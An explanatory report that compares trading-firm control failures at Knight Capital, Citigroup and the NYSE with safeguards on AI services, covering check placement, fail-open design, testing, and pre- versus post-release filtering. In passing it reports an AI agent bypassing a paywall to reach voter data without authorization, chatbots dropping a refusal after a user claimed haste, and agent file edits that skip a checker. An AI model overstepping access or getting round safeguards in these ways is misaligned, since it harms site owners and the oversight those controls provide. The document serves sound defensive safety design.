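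In July 2012, Knight was preparing SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors, due to start on August 1. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code at the same time. It began installing the new software in stages on July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. Installing software in stages often exposes a fault early, but it probably couldn't here because orders for the new program didn't start arriving until August 1.

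At about 8:01 that morning, an internal system began sending emails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to SMARS.

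Knight's staff looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. New orders then started Power Peg on those servers too, so the repair made things worse, even though undoing a recent update is usually sensible.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had traded 397 million shares in 154 companies. It held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

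### The controls the SEC found missing

Knight checked orders when customers submitted them and again in its order management system, but both checks came before the orders reached SMARS. The 212 customer orders were normal and rightly passed. The errors began when SMARS split the orders up, and Knight had no adequate check between SMARS and the exchanges.

The SEC's main example of a missing control is a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those that entered it. A simple version would allow a child order only if

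shares already bought + shares in waiting child orders + shares in the new child order ≤ shares the customer requested

If a customer wants 1,000 shares and SMARS buys them 100 at a time, the first ten child orders pass and the eleventh fails. The check works without any information about Power Peg. SMARS made an average of nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order, so the check would have caught the fault almost immediately.

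Knight had a price check that kept orders within 9.5% of the best available price, but it did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened. All 212 orders were of that kind.

Knight's capital limits could not stop orders either. Its main risk tool, PMON, showed staff the firm's positions after trades had gone through. It raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building at the opening, but PMON was not connected to the software that sent orders.

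The unwanted shares collected in the "33 Account", which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the account to any automatic control on the firm's total exposure. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of roughly $2.5 million per second. At that rate, an automatic stop would have taken effect within a second with a $2 million limit, and after about 40 seconds with a $100 million limit.

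Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect. Its compliance staff mostly listed the existing checks and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, one trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

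In the first case under the rule, Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. SEC official Daniel Hawke said in the announcement that brokers must ask of each component "what would happen if the component malfunctions" (SEC, 2013). A list of working checks does not show this, because every check can work while a gap remains between them.

The SEC notes that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the accident, as could a procedure for monitoring the emails. Both would have cost little. But comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it is the stronger protection, since it would also have limited the damage from other faults in the system.

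### Citigroup's 711 warnings

A Citigroup trader received warnings when entering a $444 billion basket of shares instead of a $58 million one in May 2022. The trader had typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. The data feed for the field that normally showed the basket's value was down, so the software used a price of −1 instead of 7,684.40. The field displayed −58,000,000, which was close enough to the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct value, but the trader did not check them.

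A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were for hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The other 646 were for soft blocks, which a trader can override. The whole list took up 40 screens. According to the notice from the FCA, Britain's other financial regulator, the trader dismissed all the soft blocks at once with a button marked "Override soft warnings".

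One of those soft blocks applied to baskets worth more than $100 million. Because of the missing data, its warning showed only that the basket's value could not be found, and it was at the bottom of the list. A single line giving the basket's value as $444 billion would have been far more useful than the other 710 warnings. A final confirmation box did show that about $196 billion remained after the hard blocks, but the trader clicked "OK".

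The program that carried out the trades then raised 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million, but the alerts did not stop the orders. The team that usually watched these alerts was on leave. The team covering for it was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and searching the news for a cause, and did not pass the alerts on. Another team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email about the other eight 20 minutes after the trader discovered the mistake and cancelled the basket.

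Automatic controls did much better. Besides the hard blocks, controls in the trading program suspended $163 billion of orders. But one of them, which suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far, was weaker than it should have been. Citigroup had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed the new setting for more than two years. On the day of the accident, the control suspended only eight orders.

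The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold and added a hard block on baskets above $4 billion. The block would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but its limit is still 69 times the $58 million the trader meant to sell. It would not stop a $580 million basket entered by typing one zero too many.

### FINRA's 2026 findings

Fourteen years after Knight's accident, FINRA still finds similar gaps at US brokers. It doesn't report how many firms have each one, so its findings don't show how common they are.

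Some firms rely on stand-alone control systems and never look at a customer's activity as a whole. Similarly, J.P. Morgan Securities counted orders separately for each connection.

Some firms also raise a limit for the day and have no procedure for resetting it afterwards. Suppose a broker raises a client's limit from $10 million to $50 million for one large trade and forgets to reset it. The client's next mistake can then be five times as large. FINRA recommends that firms approve and record each increase, then restore the original limit.

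Other firms exclude certain types of order from their price checks, including some orders for the closing auction. Knight's price check had a similar gap at the opening. FINRA also criticises firms that use tools from an exchange or another company without understanding how they work.

Its advice on soft blocks would have helped at Citigroup. Firms should write down the steps for handling an order that triggers one. Staff should record why they released the order, and a supervisor should review those reasons. This takes longer than clicking a button, so it is practical only if the system raises far fewer than 711 warnings at once.

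### The same failures in AI services

The trading cases include six kinds of failure: a check in the wrong place, an alert that cannot stop anything, an override that is too easy to use, a limit that is too loose, a route the check does not cover, and an update that breaks a check. AI services have similar weaknesses, although the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Knight's checks came too early, before the step that created the harmful orders. An AI service has the same weakness if it checks only the user's question, since the harmful text first appears in the answer. Even a service that checks the answer can release harmful text, for example if another model then translates or summarises the answer and nobody checks the new version.

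A dispute before the November 2026 US midterm elections shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether a safeguard is running. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services, which covered 151,872 answers according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). NPR covered the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the errors could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated about a third of the time.

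Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. But the researchers said they had also found Claude's answers there comparable to its answers on the web. If they are right, missing safeguards on the developer interface do not explain most of the errors. Either the same safeguards were active in both places, or they did little to prevent wrong answers. The question remains open because the comparison was internal and Anthropic said only that the safeguards "may" have been inactive.

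Anthropic's safeguards for the 2026 US midterms quite plausibly made little difference to accuracy. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) summarises their purposes as measuring and preventing political bias, detecting misuse, and directing people to accurate voting information. That summary does not mention checking each date in an answer before the user sees it. After the election, Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that the safeguards had pointed people to reliable sources. That could be true even if many answers were wrong, because a chatbot can give the wrong registration deadline next to a link to the right one.

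Microsoft's filter has clearer gaps. Microsoft says the filter does not cover audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. In an older guide, Microsoft also warned that quality might vary outside the eight languages in which it had trained and tested its main filters. Claude Code has a similar gap for agents, because some of its rules let file edits skip the checker.

An agent may also get past a control that someone else runs. *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the model bypassed the paywall on its own. A website's owner may design a paywall for human visitors, and an agent may try ways around it that few people would.

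Microsoft has also offered approved customers an "Annotate only" setting, which labels harmful content but does not block it. This is a good way to test a new filter without disrupting users. But if a developer leaves the setting on and writes no code to act on the labels, the labels have no effect, like Knight's 97 emails. The UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise had an even weaker safeguard, because its security team took three days to notice the unusual traffic.

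Citigroup's override button resembles the permission requests in coding tools, where most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Chatbots' own refusals can be just as easy to get past. In NPR's test, five chatbots first declined to recommend candidates in New York races, but four of them listed candidates to consider after NPR said the user was in a hurry. Bot Mutiny cautions that the test used few prompts and that real voters may rarely see such answers. A user's hurry does not make a list of candidates more acceptable, and it would not affect the verdict of a separate checker that read only the list.

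Whether a limit is too loose depends on who uses the service. By default, Microsoft's filter blocks content it rates as medium or high severity and lets low-severity content through. That may suit an office assistant but not a homework helper for young children. Customers can change the setting. A developer who loosens it for a test and forgets to change it back makes the same mistake Citigroup made with its 15% threshold.

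The evidence that updates break checks is weaker. Klymok (2025), a Microsoft customer, asked for help in a support forum because a content filter they had set up never responded when they tried to trigger every category. A wrong setting could cause this as easily as a faulty update. Updates are still a risk, particularly for a probe that reads a model's activations, because the probe's weights are fitted to one version of the model. If the provider retrains the model, the same harmful sentence may produce different activations, and the probe may give it a low score without reporting any error.

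### Fail closed and fail open

Citigroup's soft block on large baskets in effect failed open, because it could not calculate the basket's value and left the decision to the trader. To prevent this, FINRA recommends a substitute for missing data, such as the previous day's closing price.

Failing closed is the better choice if

p × L > b

where p is the chance that an unchecked output is harmful, L is the loss it would cause, and b is the cost of withholding one output. Suppose a checker is down for ten minutes, during which the chatbot writes 100,000 answers, one of them harmful. If withholding an answer costs each user the equivalent of 5 cents, failing closed costs $5,000 and prevents one harmful answer. That would be a poor bargain for a rude joke but an excellent one for usable instructions for a biological weapon.

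The average rate of harmful answers is a poor estimate of p during an outage, because an attacker who notices the outage can send as many requests as possible before it ends. An attacker could also cause the outage by flooding the checker with difficult requests. If 100 of the 100,000 answers were harmful, failing closed would cost only $50 for each harmful answer it prevented.

When a check fails, a service can hold some outputs and release others. In Anthropic's two-stage system, a probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. If that classifier broke, the provider could hold the 5.5% and release the rest, so most users would notice nothing. An agent could keep reading files while its checker was down but wait before sending an email or spending money.

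Both settings assume that the software can detect when the checker has stopped working. If a provider installs a checker on only seven of eight servers, the eighth may never report an error because it has no checker to fail. It could then release an eighth of the service's answers unchecked for months. A safer design releases each item only after confirming that it has a recorded pass. The eighth server would then release nothing, and users would soon complain.

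Somebody also has to be able to shut the system down when the cause of a problem is unclear. The SEC criticised Knight for having no guidance on when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight lost about $10 million for each minute that SMARS kept trading, so if the losses had built up evenly, a rule to disconnect after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. Disconnecting would have delayed customers' orders going through SMARS, which handled at least 1% of trading in listed US shares.

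### What regular tests should include

Citigroup tested its trading systems one at a time and never followed a trade through several of them. The PRA concluded that following one through could have exposed gaps between the systems. For an AI service, a full test means submitting a harmful item at the start and checking whether it reaches the user or takes effect. Testers need a safe environment for this, such as an account only they can see or a payment system that moves no real money.

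They should also send the test item to each server separately. Suppose one of eight servers has no checker and the service assigns requests to servers at random. A single test has an 87.5% chance of missing the problem, and a 99% chance of finding it requires 35 tests. Testing each server once would find it in eight tests, if a working checker always stopped the test item.

The table suggests a test for each kind of failure.

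| Failure | Test | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Check in the wrong place | Insert a harmful answer after an ordinary question | The service blocks the answer |
| Alert that cannot stop anything | Trigger an alert on a public holiday | The output stops automatically, or someone stops it in time |
| Override that is too easy | Put a dangerous request among routine ones | The reviewer rejects it |
| Limit that is too loose | Send a plausible mistake, such as a payment with an extra zero | The check blocks it |
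| Route that the check does not cover | Send the same item through every app, interface, language and file type | Every route blocks it |
| Update that breaks a check | Repeat the tests after installing an update and after undoing it | The verdicts stay the same |

The test should include undoing an update, because Knight's attempt to undo one spread the fault to seven more servers. Testers should also switch off the checker, delay it and cut off its data to confirm that the service fails the way its owner chose. The test also needs harmless items, because without them a broken checker that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

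A checker that stops all n independent test items could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, which is 1% for 300 items. This estimate applies only to attacks like those in the test, so testers need to keep adding new ones.

Tests should reflect busy periods too. Anthropic reported that about 0.51% of US conversations on its consumer app were about elections or voting in a week it studied before the midterms, compared with more than 5% on Election Day. A checker that could easily handle election questions in the earlier week might have had a long queue on Election Day.

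Rule 15c3-5 requires a review at least once a year, which is not often enough for an AI service that changes its models or filters every few weeks. A short set of tests can run automatically after each change, and people can run the slower tests, such as the holiday alert, a few times a year.

When a test finds a gap, the provider should look for the same gap in its other products, as the PRA expects banks to do. A company can have a check in one part of its business and lack it in another, as Citigroup did when it had a basket limit in New York but not in London.

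## Checking before release compared with checking after

When a check before release misses something, a check after release may still limit the damage. Some services rely on the later check alone, because it doesn't make anyone wait. Whether that is enough depends mostly on how much of the harm happens before the later check can stop it.

### What an AI company can do after release

Besides cutting off the stream, a service can withdraw text already on the screen. *The Streaming Rollback Problem*, a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, suggests removing only the offending passage and showing the reader that text was removed.

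Withdrawing an answer with a visible notice is useful when the reader would want the correction. If a chatbot gives a parent the wrong dose of a fever medicine and then silently deletes it, the parent may still remember the number. A notice gives them a reason to check the dose again. A notice does little against someone who asked how much of a poison is lethal, because that person wants to keep the answer.

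A provider can also act against the account. If a business that builds on OpenAI's models repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI says it returns an error and emails the business a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the business loses access. A business can protect its other customers by attaching a code to each person's requests, which lets OpenAI block one person at a time. OpenAI says it cannot currently reverse such a block, so someone blocked by mistake stays blocked. An attacker may open a new account, and OpenAI leaves it to the business to prevent this.

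Closing an account can stop a project that needs many answers, but the person keeps any answers they have already saved. Repair works better when the harm takes time to develop. The owner of a leaked password can change it before a thief tries it, and a user can restore a deleted folder from a backup. Both repairs require a record of what the agent did, because people have to know about the damage before they can fix it.

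### Answers that disappeared too late

In January 2025, reporters documented several cases in which the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek deleted answers it had just given. Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, asked it in English about the detention camps in Xinjiang, in western China. The chatbot produced a 677-word answer with phrases such as "mass detention", deleted it two seconds later and suggested talking about something else. An 800-word answer about Tibet disappeared just as quickly. Fortune (2025) reported similar behaviour when the chatbot was asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

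These deletions were political censorship, and the text was not dangerous. They still show that withdrawing text does little to keep it from an attentive reader. The two seconds before deletion began only when the answer was complete. If the app wrote 20 tokens per second, the 677 words took about 45 seconds to appear, enough time to read around 180 of them. A screenshot would have saved everything on screen. Li quoted the deleted passages in the article and advised readers to save their answers quickly.

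Microsoft had the same problem in February 2023, when the journalist Kevin Roose asked the Bing search engine's chatbot about its "shadow self" (BigDATAwire, 2023). The chatbot answered that this self would hack banks and nuclear plants. The answer quickly vanished, apparently because a safety filter had reacted, and the same thing happened again later in the conversation. The press reported the deleted answers anyway.

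Withdrawal can also remove harmless text. In *Content may violate usage*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that ChatGPT writes and then deletes ordinary answers, such as an email about a survey deadline. The user now takes quick screenshots. This is one person's account, and the cause may be a glitch. But if a service often withdraws harmless answers, users will learn to save everything, including the occasional harmful answer.

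### How exchanges cancel trades

A stock exchange can cancel a completed trade, so that the buyer gets the money back and the seller gets the shares back. US exchanges did this after the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Clearly erroneous’ trades to be canceled after some stocks dive to pennies* (2010), shares in the brewer Boston Beer fell from $56 to one cent and returned to $56. Major electronic exchanges cancelled trades from a 20-minute period if the price was 60% or more away from the last price before that period. Someone who sold at one cent would have got the shares back, but someone who sold at $25 would not, because that price was only 55% below $56.

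In September 2010 the SEC approved rules that left exchanges less discretion. A filing by NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange, in the Federal Register (2022) sets out the limits. During the main trading day, a trade was generally "clearly erroneous" if its price differed from the previous sale by 10% for stocks costing up to $25, 5% for those costing up to $50, and 3% for more expensive ones. The limits were wider when an event affected twenty or more stocks.

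Knight's accident affected 154 stocks, which probably explains why so few of its trades qualified for cancellation. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) cancelled trades in only six of the stocks and let all of Knight's trades in the other 148 stand. In those six, it cancelled only trades beyond certain prices, such as $5.91 or more for the stock with the symbol KWK, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange*.

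The cancellation rules depend on how unusual a price is, so a trade at a normal price stands even if it was sent by mistake. SEC chair Mary Schapiro refused to go beyond those rules for Knight. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* quotes her as seeing no good reason to "socialize the losses" from the firm's technology mistakes. Cancelling more trades would have passed part of Knight's loss to the people on the other side, who had done nothing wrong and might already have spent the money.

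Exchanges can also halt trading in a stock. According to CMS's *SEC* (2012), Schapiro said automatic halts in some of the affected stocks had helped limit the damage from Knight's orders. Like cutting off a streamed output, a halt temporarily prevents further harm but does not undo completed trades.

### Why exchanges now try to prevent bad trades

Since 2013, exchanges have also used price bands, which block a trade if its price is too far from the stock's average over the previous five minutes. If the best quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses. NYSE Arca argued in 2022 that the bands "could be considered to offer superior protection" because they stop a bad trade from happening. It therefore proposed that trades inside the bands should nearly always stand, and the change took effect that October. Traders can now be more certain that an exchange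 won't undo a trade they have already relied on.

NYSE Arca kept cancellation for cases that the bands can't handle, such as trading outside the main session or a wrong reference price. Suppose a company combines every ten of its shares into one, so a $5 share should become a $50 share. If the stock opens at $5 by mistake, the exchange sets the bands at $4.50 and $5.50, and trades at the wrong prices between them go through. Officials can later substitute the correct $50 reference price and cancel the trades.

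A failure of this kind happened at the NYSE on January 24, 2023. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026) explains that staff had left a backup system running overnight, so the main system treated the opening auctions for 2,824 stocks as already complete and skipped them. In 84 of those stocks, the first trades were far from the normal price, and those trades set the price bands. Trading in all 84 paused almost immediately. The exchange cancelled more than 4,000 trades and paid its members over $5.77 million for their losses.

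One company's share price swung by more than 27% within milliseconds of the opening, but people took far longer to find the cause. At 9:48, the New York Stock Exchange announced that all its systems were working. At about 10:09, 39 minutes after the market opened, staff discovered that auctions were missing. *NYSE fined US$9 million by SEC over glitch that disrupted stock market* (Stempel, 2026) reports that they needed 83 minutes to recognise the scope of the damage. They may have needed longer, because the SEC found that they were still working out how many stocks were affected at that point. The SEC fined the exchange more than three years after the event.

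### A formula for choosing between the two checks

Let p be the share of outputs that are harmful, and H the harm each one does if nothing stops it. Without a check, the average harm per output is pH.

A check before release catches a share r of the harmful outputs and prevents all the harm they would have done. It also delays every output, harmless ones included, at a cost of D each. The average cost per output is

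pH(1 − r) + D

A check after release catches a share r′. By the time it acts, a share q of the harm has already happened, so it prevents only the remaining 1 − q. The average cost is

pH[1 − r′(1 − q)]

Suppose false blocks cost the same under both arrangements. Checking first is then better if

pH[r − r′(1 − q)] > D

The left side is the extra harm that checking first prevents, and the right side is the cost of the delay.

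The later check should usually catch more, because it can read the finished answer, take its time and look at what the user did next. Suppose r is 0.90 and r′ is 0.97. If the delay costs nothing, checking first wins only if

q > 1 − 0.90/0.97 ≈ 7%

If 5% of the harm happens before the later check acts, that check prevents 97% of the remaining 95%, or about 92% of the total, compared with 90% for the earlier check. If half the harm happens first, the later check prevents only 48.5%.

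The values 0.90 and 0.97 are illustrative, but some evidence supports the later check's advantage. In a test, Kavumba and colleagues' streaming checker caught 92.6% of harmful answers by the end of the first harmful sentence and another 2.5% later in the answer. Using 0.926 and 0.951 in the formula lowers the break-even value of q to 2.6%. Qwen's whole-answer checker likewise scored slightly higher than its streaming version. A person reviewing the case the next day would have more evidence than any of these programs, so a larger gap is plausible.

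The later check also misses any harmful output it doesn't examine. If a team reviews a random tenth of all conversations and recognises 97% of the harmful ones it reads, r′ is 0.097. In that case, checking before release prevents more harm for every value of q, though the drawbacks of the delay could still outweigh this benefit.

### A rude reply, weapons instructions, a password and a payment

The table applies the formula to four cases, again with r = 0.90 and r′ = 0.97. It values people's time at $18 an hour, so a one-second delay costs half a cent. The check on the bank transfer takes two seconds. The other inputs are rough assumptions, chosen to show how the answer changes.

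| Harmful output | p | H | q | Extra harm prevented by checking first, per output | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude reply | 1 in 1,000 | $0.50 | 50% | 0.02 cents | 0.5 cents | After |
| Weapons instructions | 1 in 10 million | $1 million | 90% | 8.0 cents | 0.5 cents | Before |
| Password leaked for an hour | 1 in 100,000 | $5,000 | 50% | 2.1 cents | 0.5 cents | Before |
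| Instant bank transfer to a fraudster | 1 in 10,000 | $2,000 | 90% | 16 cents | 1 cent | Before |

An apology and a better answer can repair much of the harm from a rude reply, so delaying everyone's replies by one second costs about 24 times what it saves. A 36-millisecond delay, like SentGuard's, would cost only 0.018 cents, which is close to what it would save. A provider that already runs a fast buffer for more serious reasons might as well use it to catch insults.

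The $1 million harm for the weapons instructions assumes that one reader in 1,000 would use them to do $1 billion of damage. The table puts q at 90% instead of 100% because closing the account might stop the user from asking a necessary follow-up question. Nobody knows the true value of H, but it would have to be about 16 times smaller than $1 million before the delay outweighed the benefit.

In the password case, the better check depends on how quickly someone responds to the leak. Suppose half the expected harm happens in the first hour, half the rest in the second hour, and so on. With the half-cent delay, checking after release is better if the owner changes the password within about 17 minutes of the leak. If the delay cost nothing, the limit would be about six and a half minutes. A program that detects the leak and changes the password automatically could meet either limit, but a weekly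 review could not.

The transfer is dangerous because the fraudster can move the money on at once. If the bank waits until evening to send payments and lets customers cancel them, q is close to zero and the more accurate later check looks better. But any check before evening is still a check before release, because the bank hasn't sent the payment yet. An email program that waits ten seconds so the sender can press "undo" works the same way.

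### Delay, false blocks and users who leave

Checking before release makes users wait, and nearly all of them have asked for nothing harmful. This is a persuasive argument for checking after release when the product is an office assistant and the checker is slow. It is less persuasive if the provider releases text sentence by sentence, because the reader may not notice the wait.

False blocks are often the more serious cost. A later check has more context and can send a doubtful case to a reviewer without interrupting anyone. If the earlier check wrongly blocks an additional share f of outputs, and each mistake costs b, the right side of the formula becomes D + f × b. If f is 0.4% and a blocked user just rephrases the question, at a cost of 20 cents, false blocks add only 0.08 cents per output.

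Some users lose much more time. When OpenAI blocks a legitimate biology or cybersecurity request, it advises the user to narrow the request and leave out unnecessary detail. If the blocks continue, the user can send support the exact message, the time and a description of the task. At the same hourly rate, ten minutes of this would cost $3. That would raise the cost of false blocks to 1.2 cents per output, more than twice the cost of the delay. Checking first would still be worthwhile for weapons instructions and, by a small margin, for the password.

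Mistakes in checks after release can also do serious harm. A service may wrongly delete an answer that someone is using, or permanently close an account. A provider can reduce these errors by having a person confirm the decision. OpenAI says it may temporarily revoke a user's access over cybersecurity concerns after human review and warnings.

A stricter service may also drive users to one with no checks, where they can do more harm. Suppose a share m of harmful requests moves to such a service. The harm that remains, as a share of the original, is

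1 − r(1 − m)

With r at 0.90 and q at 50%, checking first would prevent less harm than checking after if more than 46% of harmful requests moved to an unchecked service. With q at 90%, that threshold rises to 89%. The objection is fairly strong when a later check can repair much of the harm, but weak when it can repair little, as with weapons instructions. These figures also assume that the unchecked service is equally capable and that nobody would leave because of the later check.

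The best argument for checking first is that some harm is permanent. Closing DeepSeek's Xinjiang answer after two seconds did not make Li forget it, and a ban cannot erase weapons instructions that someone has already written down. The earlier check also misses some weapons instructions, and the harm from those is just as permanent, but with these numbers it prevents 90% of the harm from such instructions, while the later check prevents less than 10%. A better objection to checking first is that most of what chatbots write cannot do permanent harm, so the case for holding answers about nerve agents does not justify delaying cooking recipes and emails.

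### Running both checks

A provider can use different checks in different cases. Suppose the later check would catch every harmful output that the earlier one catches, plus 70% of those the earlier one misses. This matches the figures above, since 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.97. The table shows how much of the original harm remains.

| Share of harm done before the later check acts | Earlier check only | Later check only | Both |
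|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| 50% | 10% | 51.5% | 6.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 90.3% | 9.3% |

Adding a check after release helps most when it can still undo the harm. For weapons instructions, it barely changes the total harm directly, but it can improve future decisions about what to hold.

A service can hold outputs only for suspicious users, as OpenAI sometimes does before taking stronger measures. Suppose monitoring flags 1% of users, who receive 80% of the service's rude replies because they try to provoke rudeness. Rude replies are then 80 times as common in this group as on average, and checking before release prevents about 1.7 cents of harm per reply instead of 0.02. Holding replies to these users for a second is worth half a cent, and the other 99% of users don't have to wait.

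The weakness of this design is that a user has to do something suspicious first. That is acceptable for insults, but one set of weapons instructions may be all an attacker needs. A provider should therefore check every user's answers on the most dangerous subjects before releasing them. It should probably also rely more on checks before release if it keeps no records of a customer's conversations, because a reviewer would have little to look at afterwards. OpenAI applies additional measures to individual cybersecurity requests from organisations that have arranged for it to retain no data.

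Later review can also uncover faults in the earlier checks. The night before the NYSE's failed opening, an automated test of the backup system failed, partly because that system was still running. Staff knew of another reason for the failure and marked the test as resolved without investigating fully. Afterward, the exchange required a second person's approval before anyone could mark a failed test as resolved. It also added a separate test that the backup is off and a check that each auction has taken place.

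A provider can use later review to decide where to set an AI checker's blocking threshold. Suppose a harmful answer costs $10, a false block costs 20 cents, and reviewers read 1,000 released answers that scored just below the threshold. Blocking those answers would have saved money if more than about 2% of them were harmful. If 30 are harmful, blocking them all would have prevented $300 of harm and cost $194 in false blocks, so the provider should lower the threshold. If only 10 are harmful, it would have prevented $100 of harm and cost $198.

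Reviewers checking released answers need to choose carefully which ones to read, because few are harmful. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful and the check before release blocks 90% of harmful answers, only about one released answer in 100,000 is harmful. A random sample of 1,000 released answers would have about a 1% chance of containing one. Reading answers that the checker nearly blocked is much more efficient, but it misses harmful answers that the checker confidently scored as safe. User reports and a slower, stronger checker can find some of those.

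Reviewers should also read a sample of the blocked answers. If only 5 of 1,000 answers just above the threshold are harmful, blocking them prevented $50 of harm but cost $199, and the provider should raise the threshold. A provider that studies only the harmful answers the check missed will keep making the check stricter, because it never counts the harmless answers the check blocks.
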